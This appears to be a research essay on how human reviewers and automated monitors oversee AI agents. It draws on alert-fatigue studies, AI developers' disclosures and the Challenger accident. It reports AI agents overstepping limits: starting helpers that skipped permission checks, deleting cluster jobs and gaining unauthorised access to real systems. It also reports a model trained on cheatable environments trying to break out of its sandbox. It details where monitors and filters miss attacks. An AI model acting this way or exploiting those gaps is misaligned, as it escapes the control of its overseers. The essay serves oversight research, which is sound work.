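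### Late in the day and after a bad visit

*Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Ibanez and Toffel, looks more closely at working conditions, with detailed results for 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska and two counties in other states. It compares different visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so a strict inspector or a dirty kitchen affects both visits alike. This deals with the assignment problem better than most studies do.

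Inspectors recorded 3.7% fewer violations at an establishment for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. After four hours, the drop was about 14%. On more than four-fifths of the days, though, inspectors made no more than three visits, which lasted about an hour each on average. The figures are therefore weak evidence about an auditor who reads transcripts for eight hours without a break.

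Inspectors also recorded 5% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, and about 10% fewer when the expected overrun was more than an hour and a half. They made these visits shorter but found violations at about the same rate per hour. Ibanez and Toffel conclude that the inspectors wanted to get home, not that tiredness slowed them down. If auditors behave similarly, they will be most careless with a long transcript that arrives just before the end of a shift. The company could let them hand over an unfinished case, which a restaurant inspector can't easily do.

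The risk of finishing late reduced the number of less serious violations recorded but had no detectable effect on critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. In Braun's experiment, by contrast, time pressure did not affect how well accountants counted errors, but it made them miss signs of deliberate wrongdoing. Both results make sense if people in a hurry concentrate on what they have been told is important. The inspection reports in these areas marked critical violations as priorities, while Braun's accountants had no form telling them to look for a suspicious pattern. Labelling flags by severity should therefore help a rushed auditor with known dangers, but not with signs of trouble that nobody thought to label.

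The results of one inspection also affected the next. Inspectors recorded 1.7% more violations for each additional violation at the previous establishment. An inspector coming from a restaurant with no violations would therefore record about 8% fewer than one coming from a restaurant with five. If the previous establishment had clearly deteriorated since its last inspection, inspectors recorded about 8% more violations at the next. They did not become noticeably more lenient after visiting one that had clearly improved.

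The food inspectors became stricter after a bad visit, which seems to conflict with the experiments by Levari and colleagues, in which people who saw more clear-cut cases became less willing to condemn borderline ones. The inspectors behaved more like people searching images, who find a larger share of the targets when targets are common. The difference may be that Levari's participants adjusted gradually over hundreds of trials, whereas a filthy kitchen is a vivid reminder of what can go wrong. One confirmed sabotage attempt might likewise make an auditor more alert, while weeks of blatant shortcuts might make smaller ones seem acceptable, but nobody has tested this.

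In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effect of bad visits were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Better scheduling is therefore worthwhile, particularly as it can cost very little, but it won't be enough to fix a poor review process.

### Overridden alerts in clinics

Medical record systems are closer to AI review, because software raises an alert and a person decides how to respond. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. The system had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and tests that were due, and 326,000 alerts about allergies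 or dangerous drug combinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean people are ignoring danger. For example, a patient may have had the vaccine elsewhere, or taken two drugs together for years without trouble. Ancker and colleagues couldn't judge which overrides were correct. In the earlier example of 1,009 flags, the careful and honest auditor closes 981, or 97%, and the auditor who reads nothing closes 100%. A manager who saw only the 97% might think the careful auditor was negligent. High approval rates for AI agents' requests are ambiguous for the same reason.

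Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Three additional reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. This suggests that extra and repeated reminders around each decision do more harm than the total amount of work.

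These comparisons are between clinicians, so other differences between them could explain the results. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients, for whom some of the advice may be unsuitable. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' average number of illnesses, but not for whether each reminder was useful. Their results agree with the laboratory studies of false alarms, in which people responded less to unreliable warnings. But the results can't establish that clinicians responded less to useful reminders as well as useless ones.

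Clinicians were more likely to override a repeated alert if they had overridden it the first time. For reminders, they overrode 88% of repeats after an initial override and 52% after an initial acceptance. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Repeating an override is usually sensible if nothing has changed. In AI review, however, an auditor who approved an agent's harmless disabling of a log may approve it again when the agent is hiding something. Grouping identical flags would save auditors time, but the software should separate out any repeat in which the agent's other actions differ.

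Ancker and colleagues found little sign that attention to alerts declines over time, as alert fatigue is commonly understood. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had a response rate that peaked early and then declined. It was for flu vaccines, and probably became less useful as more patients got vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving over 4,000 a year, so they may have been fatigued before the new ones appeared. The researchers also cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

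Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The review cautions that the study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts and observed them at only one point in time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' condition, found that 30 of 48 studies reported mainly negative effects from alerts, and that staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms. These reviews make a good case that excessive alerts are a burden, but they don't show how many patients were harmed because someone ignored a real alert.

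### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts, but one study found that they responded to the true ones anyway. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records from five control centres for 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. There was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts didn't ignore more of the true ones or react more slowly, and aircraft didn't come too close more often at those centres. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

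The study could have missed a modest effect because it had only about 260 true alerts and five centres to compare. About half of the alerts were also true, a far higher share than most auditors can expect. Other estimates of false or unnecessary alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were a nuisance. Their method relied partly on whether controllers responded, so it can't measure how often controllers wrongly ignored a real danger. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false. That rate is about as bad as the one in the earlier example of a queue, and the finding by Wickens and colleagues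 is no evidence that people would stay responsive when so many alerts are false.

Part of the difference between clinics and control centres probably comes from what people know before an alert arrives. A controller is already watching the aircraft on radar, so she can check an alert immediately without having to decide how far to trust it, and she may have dealt with the problem before the software detected it. A doctor who gets a drug alert may have to look through the patient's history to find out whether it matters.

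A conflict alert also concerns the controller's main task, keeping aircraft apart, whereas a reminder may interrupt a doctor who is trying to do something else. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, and one explained that they had opened it for another purpose. A controller who ignores a real conflict will also see the aircraft converge within minutes, while a doctor may never learn that an overridden reminder mattered.

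Like the controller, the auditor of AI agents has the advantage that judging flags is her main task. In most other ways she is more like the doctor. She usually learns what an agent did only when a flag arrives, nearly all of her flags are false, and she seldom hears about her misses. A company could help her by having her follow the work of a few agents closely, so that she knew what was normal for them and could notice trouble before the monitor did.

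The drawback of keeping the same auditor is that familiarity may lead them to report fewer problems. Returning factory inspectors recorded 4% fewer violations, and returning food inspectors about 11% fewer. Having the auditor follow the agents' work without getting to know the engineers might reduce this effect, as might replacing the auditor after a fixed period. The inspection records give a rough estimate of how much familiarity reduces reporting, but there is no comparable figure for the benefit of knowing the agents well.

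### What reviewers admit

None of these records show whether someone read a file before signing it, so researchers have asked accountants in anonymous surveys about "premature sign-off", which means marking an audit step as complete without doing it. In John Grant Rhode's survey for an American commission in the 1970s, more than half of the accountants who replied said they had done this. David Otley and Bernard Pierce surveyed senior accountants at large firms in Ireland in the 1990s and found that such behaviour was more common among those who thought their time budgets were hard to meet.

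The link with time budgets is consistent with the food-inspection records, although accountants who cut corners may also be more inclined to blame the budget. Impossible budgets can persist because nobody reports that they can't be met. An accountant who skips a step, or finishes it at home without recording the hours, appears to have met the target, and the firm may use the same target next year. A manager who wants 300 flags closed by Thursday could make the same mistake, because if the auditors skim to clear the queue, 300 flags a week will look like a reasonable workload in the log.

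People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true rates are probably higher than the surveys indicate. A method called randomized response gives them some protection. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth. If it lands tails, she answers honestly. No single "yes" is then an admission, but the group's answers still reveal how common the behaviour is. If *p* is the share who have closed a flag unread, then

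share answering "yes" = 1/2 + *p*/2

If 60% answer "yes", *p* is 20%. The method needs many respondents because the coin tosses add a lot of noise. With 1,000 people, the standard error of that 20% would be about three percentage points. With 30, it would be about 18 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless for one company's review team. Several companies could pool their answers, but only if their auditors trusted the arrangement.

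Computer security analysts are probably the closest existing profession to auditors of AI agents. They work in security operations centres, where software flags suspicious network activity and staff decide whether it is an attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied what these analysts think of their alarms. The study is qualitative, so the figure in its title shouldn't be read as a measured rate. People can also easily disagree about which alarms are false. Often the software correctly detects unusual activity that turns out to be legitimate, such as an administrator copying a large number of files. A flag on an agent that switched off a log to save time would cause the same disagreement. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce burnout and improve analysts' decisions.

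Security Magazine reports that 62% of respondents to a 2022 industry survey said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. That is good evidence that analysts are dissatisfied, but not that they miss attacks. It is much easier for respondents to complain about too many alerts than to admit they ignored an important one.

A more recent study tested analysts instead of relying on their opinions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a true security problem and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification.

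The 83% is only a rough estimate because the sample is so small. It also means little unless we know how many of the alarms were real, as with the earlier auditor who approved everything. The analysts' poor explanations could mean that they recognised familiar patterns they couldn't put into words, or that they made lucky guesses. An AI company that requires a written reason for every closed flag has the same difficulty interpreting explanations, because some honest auditors will explain a correct decision badly and a bribed auditor has a strong incentive to write a convincing explanation.

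## What AI developers disclose about their human reviewers

AI companies have also published some figures about their own reviewers, mostly from Anthropic. The figures cover users who approve an agent's commands before it runs them and specialists who read flagged transcripts afterwards.

### Users who approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company worried about "approval fatigue", a form of alert fatigue. By August 2026 the acceptance rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

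As with the override rates in clinics, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can say no. But a user can reject a plan simply because she wants something different, so the contrast between this figure and the high approval rate proves little about how well people spot danger.

Anthropic then came much closer to an answer by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A software classifier, the core of what Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

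| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the software and the tester, the pair would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the software alone. The testers' misses also overlapped with the software's, which made an already weak second check weaker. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the software allowed, rather than six.

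The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Habituation would explain the drop. The late figure may also partly reflect who got that far, since people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

Users rejected so few of the dangerous commands that manual approval is unreliable even allowing for the test's limitations. People might be more careful with their own code than in a test project where they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing approval requests with its classifier. But even if users rejected four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still approve nearly half.

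Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks.

From 14 August, the company made the classifier the default on several subscription plans. Users now approve commands one by one only if the classifier has blocked three in a row or 20 in a session, though Claude may also ask them directly before going ahead. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that this was arguably worse than careful manual approval. The August experiment suggests that few users had been reviewing commands carefully.

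Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

All these people were trying to write software, and approving commands interrupted that work. An auditor whose main job is to judge flags should do much better than 13.6%. The result is more relevant to Anthropic's own employees than to such auditors, and it supports the company's earlier view that employees' approval of commands is a weak safeguard.

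### From 10,000 flags to 20 transcripts

Anthropic's specialist reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to use AI systems safely even if the systems can't be trusted. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A researcher read summaries of the flags left after filtering, plus about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags raised.

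Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a larger system in April, with two monitors that each have their own chain of filters. The table compares the two accounts.

| Each week | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | about 10,000 | not given |
| Flags left after the false-alarm filter | not given | 5% of one monitor's flags |
| Summaries sent to a researcher | not given | about 30 from that monitor |
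| Transcripts that people read | about 20 | about 50 |

If the monitors still raised 10,000 flags a week in April, and the two filters together removed 95% of them, 500 would remain. People would read a tenth of those, or 0.5% of the original flags.

People read a far smaller share of all agent activity. In April, each monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. If people read between 0.2% and 0.5% of flags, they read roughly two to five in every 100,000 pieces of monitored activity. This calculation mixes figures from different months and different units, but it agrees with the estimate by Pistillo and colleagues that people review less than 0.01%.

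Fifty transcripts a week could be enough if the filters select the right ones. Anthropic tested one chain of filters by adding five staged attacks to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%. The filters also dropped two real incidents in which a model had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, although a monitor had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filters focus on the most serious kinds of risk.

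Anthropic's August risk report gave more detail. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the later filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but missed most of the genuine cases in two of the company's tests. People were still reading about 50 transcripts a week. A 185-fold cut would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 54, so the filters may be cutting flags to roughly the number researchers have time to read.

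OpenAI's figures are similar. In March 2026 it reported that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts had gone to people over five months, or about 46 a week.

These workloads are light compared with the earlier example of 1,009 flags a week. One person could spend half an hour on each of 50 transcripts in 25 hours. Nothing in the published volumes suggests that the specialists at either company are skimming. The shortage of human attention occurs earlier, when software discards flags before anyone reads them.

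### Problems that people found late

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed several failures that people discovered late or by chance. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the case of an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored automatically. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

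Another failure lasted eleven months. According to The Next Web, a setting that turned off the blocking of biological-weapons content for contractors also turned off the logging of flags, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access during this time. When Anthropic later had a model search the old transcripts, the model marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams. ai.rud.is reports that 62 did not come from people testing the safeguards, and that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

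The reviewers of that traffic received no flags, so they had none to misjudge. To them, a broken connection would have looked the same as a period when nothing was flagged. A company could detect this kind of failure by sending a known bad case through the whole system every day and raising an alarm if it didn't reach the reviewers.

In a smaller incident, agents refused to do parts of a task and their human operators didn't notice. Someone found the refusals three days later in a manual review, according to a news report on Webull.

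The most serious late discovery came from tests of the models' hacking abilities. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

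In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had observed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The office repeated the first question because Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed it.

These cases can't show how often reviewers fail, because they include only problems that someone eventually found and the company chose to publish. A company that publishes more will therefore look worse than one that publishes less. The cases also provide little evidence about the quality of auditors' judgment, because in most of them no flag reached an auditor. But they show that serious problems can go unreviewed for days or months even if every auditor is honest and alert.

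For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make one highly robust.

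METR acknowledges limits to this exercise. A company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could remove or anonymise details. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. Even so, METR needs continued access, which puts it under a mild form of the pressure faced by Gujarat's pollution auditors, who needed factories to hire them again.

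### The number nobody publishes

A company can test its whole review process with staged attacks. The chance that an auditor escalates a staged attack is a product of three factors:

P(attack escalated) = P(monitor flags it) × P(filters pass it on) × P(auditor escalates it)

Anthropic has published estimates for the first two stages, the monitor and the filters. In February the monitor flagged 91% of one set of staged attacks, and in April the filters passed on 80% of another set. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 73% of attacks would reach auditors, although the tests used different attacks and different versions of the system. The whole process would then catch about 69% of attacks if auditors escalated 95% of those they received, and about 36% if they escalated half.

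No company publishes the last factor. GovAI recommends that companies report it, along with the share of agents' output they monitor, the share of staged attacks that reach a person, and the delay before detection. It adds that the results mean little unless the staged attacks resemble real ones. Anthropic has since published quite a lot about its coverage and filters, so the largest gap in its account is now information about its human reviewers' verdicts.

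OpenAI used a different test, and reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave blatantly 10 times and subtly 90 times, and employees report only the blatant cases. A monitor that caught those 10 and nothing else would get a perfect score. The earlier method of comparing two auditors' lists has the same weakness.

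The best disclosed evidence about human reviewers' verdicts concerns flags on training environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. A flawed environment may reward cheating. To test how much this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that software flagged. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

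Anthropic hasn't said how often this happened or why. The backlog suggests that reviewers were short of time, but they may also have misunderstood the flaws, or become used to false alarms and stopped looking closely. More staff would help clear a backlog, training would help reviewers understand the flaws, and fewer false alarms would help them stay attentive.

The company has chosen to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, a change similar to New York's stricter emissions rule for newer cars, which left garages less room to be lenient. The company also expects to work more closely with the people who build the environments to make its flags more accurate. That is a sensible way to improve the software, but the experiments on sincere bias suggest keeping the reviewers themselves at some distance from those people.

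No developer has disclosed any measure of its reviewers' honesty or the pressure they face. The specialists who read the transcripts work for the company whose product they review, and a serious escalation could delay a release. In other industries, people have lost their jobs for insisting that a problem was real. Companies have not said whether reviewers' managers are also responsible for release dates, whether anyone rereads closed flags, or how often a senior person overrules an escalation. They could publish all of this without helping attackers.

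There are some reasons to expect these reviewers to be conscientious. An AI control researcher studies AI misbehaviour, so a real example helps her own work, whereas a garage mechanic gains nothing by failing a customer's car. At Anthropic, staff also report strange behaviour on the internal messaging system, where colleagues can follow it up. That makes a reported case harder to suppress, but it doesn't help when the first reader closes a case without reporting it.

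Escalation doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation either. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. It also says it has not evaluated how well its investigations catch misbehaving models, but it expects them to catch blatant cases and perhaps not subtle ones. A reviewer who sees that the subtle cases she escalates lead to no action may reasonably stop escalating them.

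### A hazard analysis from public documents

Researchers can still study how a review process might fail without data from inside the companies. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three established methods of safety analysis to their generic AI company. All three are based on the idea that accidents can result from how people, software and rules interact, even when no single part has broken.

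The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, checks a written plan for missing responsibilities. Carlucci and colleagues assembled such a plan from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and current laws. For each control, they asked who operates it, what that person can do and how that person learns whether it worked. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but much less detailed about who maintains the rules behind them. In these documents, they found someone with authority to expand an AI system's use but nobody with matching authority to restrict it, though companies may have such people and not mention them.

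The second, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses a company wants to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls whom, then ask what would happen if someone gave each command too late, wrongly or not at all. In one example, the safety team orders an agent to stop only after the agent has done damage, because the warning sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. The OpenAI incident described earlier was similar, with most of the delay coming after a person had begun the review.

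The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is the most relevant to auditors. Analysts use it to describe work as linked activities and examine what happens when several of them vary at once, each within its normal range. The model has four main activities: an engineer assigns a task, the agent writes code, a reviewer decides whether to accept it, and a monitoring team examines the session. The company's policies influence all four.

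That shared influence leads to what Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift. Over several months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate. Someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Reviewers have more code to check under the same review requirements. Each change is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures cause them all, and they all weaken the controls.

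If three independent checks each catch 70% of harmful changes, 2.7% get past all three. If each check's catch rate falls to 50%, 12.5% get through, nearly five times as many. An auditor who examined one check at a time could easily miss this increase, because no single check has become dramatically worse.

Anthropic's later account of its training environments partly supports the idea, since the amount of work outgrew the people and software checking it. But the account describes one process falling behind, not several controls weakening together. The company also noticed the problem and stopped for a month to fix it, and after the July incidents it extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. Drift may therefore be uneven, with controls loosening in quiet periods and tightening after something goes wrong.

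Carlucci and colleagues also call the tendency to accept an agent's own account of its work "rationale-anchored review". A reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, then confirms that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. They argue that this happens to careful reviewers too, so more time would not solve it.

They infer this from how the work is organised and did not test it on reviewers. The nearest evidence comes from software, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary or the results of its commands. When Anthropic added the commentary and results, the classifier got worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the verdict.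 Because it added both together, we can't tell from the test how much of the decline came from the agent's commentary.

A company could try the same approach with human auditors, who would see the user's request and the agent's commands, record a provisional verdict, and only then read the agent's explanation. They should see the request from the start, because a version of the classifier that saw only commands blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If auditors often changed a provisional "escalate" to "harmless" after reading the explanation, the company could check whether those explanations were true.

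Two further patterns affect an auditor's sense of what is normal. When a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitors remain tuned to the old model. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly compare new work with earlier work by the same kind of agent, so a consistent bias could come to look like ordinary practice.

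The analysis cannot show how likely any of these hazards is. Carlucci and colleagues lacked data on frequency and severity, so they deliberately did not rank the hazards. The third method is meant for observing people at work, but they had only published descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen, which would not mention a reviewer who signs without reading. They acknowledge that other analysts could reach different results from the same documents, and that they used a language model to suggest some of the candidate patterns. The drift and anchoring patterns are based on the assumption that people are doing their best, so they do not cover bribery or collusion.

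Access to a company's records would settle some of these questions. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly report the delay between alert and intervention, the amount of agent-written code relative to the number of reviewers, the age of permission exceptions and the quality of a sample of reviews. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they propose that developers publish only summaries and give the full data in confidence to a designated outside auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

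## Case reports of organisations that approved what had been flagged

The hazard analysis of drift drew only on public documents. Accident investigators can find out how people actually worked, because they can demand internal memos and question witnesses under oath. They did this in detail for the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers and managers approved designs that somebody had already questioned. Evidence of how people work inside AI companies is still mostly testimony from current and former employees.

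### Damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, with the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

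The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the seals. When tests and flights damaged the seals, both organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems |
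| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary seal | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the third flight |
| 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the backup seal might not work once the joint had opened | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no backup, and the shuttle kept flying |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged seals again on the tenth flight | Engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and found that a seal missing 0.095 inches still held |
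| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, with the joint at 53°F, gas got past primary seals | Thiokol and NASA accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | Gas ate 0.171 inches into a primary seal in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup | Marshall's booster manager put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

In 1977, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

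The 1984 limits came from calculations and tests, but the damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Engineers explained that the seal had never seated properly, and that a leak check at higher pressure would catch such cases. Managers at Thiokol and Marshall still believed they had ample margin as long as technicians did the stricter check. But the check probably made damage more common, because the test pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the seals.

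Officials above Marshall knew much less. Jesse Moore, who was responsible for the final review, had not heard of the launch constraint or the six waivers. The booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that he had told everyone about the seals, but the Presidential Commission found no mention of them in several inches of paper certifying that Challenger was ready to fly.

### The night before the launch

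On 27 January, forecasters expected it to be about 26°F at launch time the next morning. In a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers raised concerns about the seals. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as advice to delay and thought more senior NASA officials should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell the senior officials.

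When the conference resumed at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials later said they rejected this advice because the data "didn't hold together". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* points out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold and gave them some reason to doubt the data. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

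Thiokol's team asked for a break to talk privately, and during the break the company's senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking agreement from their engineers. One of the managers told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had opposed the launch earlier that evening but changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol then sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The Presidential Commission noted with concern that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

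Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, testified that a contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe, but at the meeting his team had to prove that it was unsafe. An auditor faces the same reversal of the burden of proof if her manager expects her to approve an action whenever she can't prove that the agent meant harm.

The engineers also weakened their own case by charting only flights with damaged seals. Among those flights, damage seemed to occur at any temperature. Including the undamaged flights reveals a link between cold and damage, because all four launches at 63°F or colder had damaged seals, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a half-percent chance of the four coldest launches all being among the seven damaged ones. An auditor who looks only at flagged transcripts can make the same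 mistake. To judge whether a switched-off log is a bad sign, she also needs to know how often agents switch off logs in sessions that turn out to be harmless.

### Did the managers know?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started her research on Challenger expecting to find that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule. After years in the archives, she concluded in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that they had mostly followed the rules. She traced a sequence that the booster team repeated many times:

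1. The team sees a sign of danger, such as a burnt seal.
2. It formally acknowledges that the risk is higher than it thought.
3. It investigates the problem with its normal engineering methods.
4. It finds an explanation and a safety margin, and officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, so the accepted damage becomes the standard against which the team judges the next sign of danger.

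This is the normalization of deviance. The fifth step resembles the near-miss experiments described earlier, in which lucky escapes made the same risk feel smaller. Vaughan adds that two features of the organisation kept the cycle going. Engineers had come to treat tight budgets and schedules as ordinary conditions of the job, so working around a known flaw did not feel like misconduct. Each level also gave the one above it a shorter summary, so senior officials had little chance to notice that the standard had changed.

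The rival interpretation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and launched anyway. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes the commission's version, in which managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. They also had a motive, because NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's concern that NASA was downgrading safety and quality control while the pressure to launch more often grew.

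"Should have known" fits both explanations, so the useful evidence is what people believed at the time. Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan's explanation for most of the period. He said test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. If managers had been overriding their engineers for years, we would expect the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch to have objected to the earlier flights too.

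By the summer of 1985, though, Boisjoly no longer thought the damage was normal. In July, six months before the accident, he wrote to Lund, warning Thiokol's management that the seals could cause a loss of human life.

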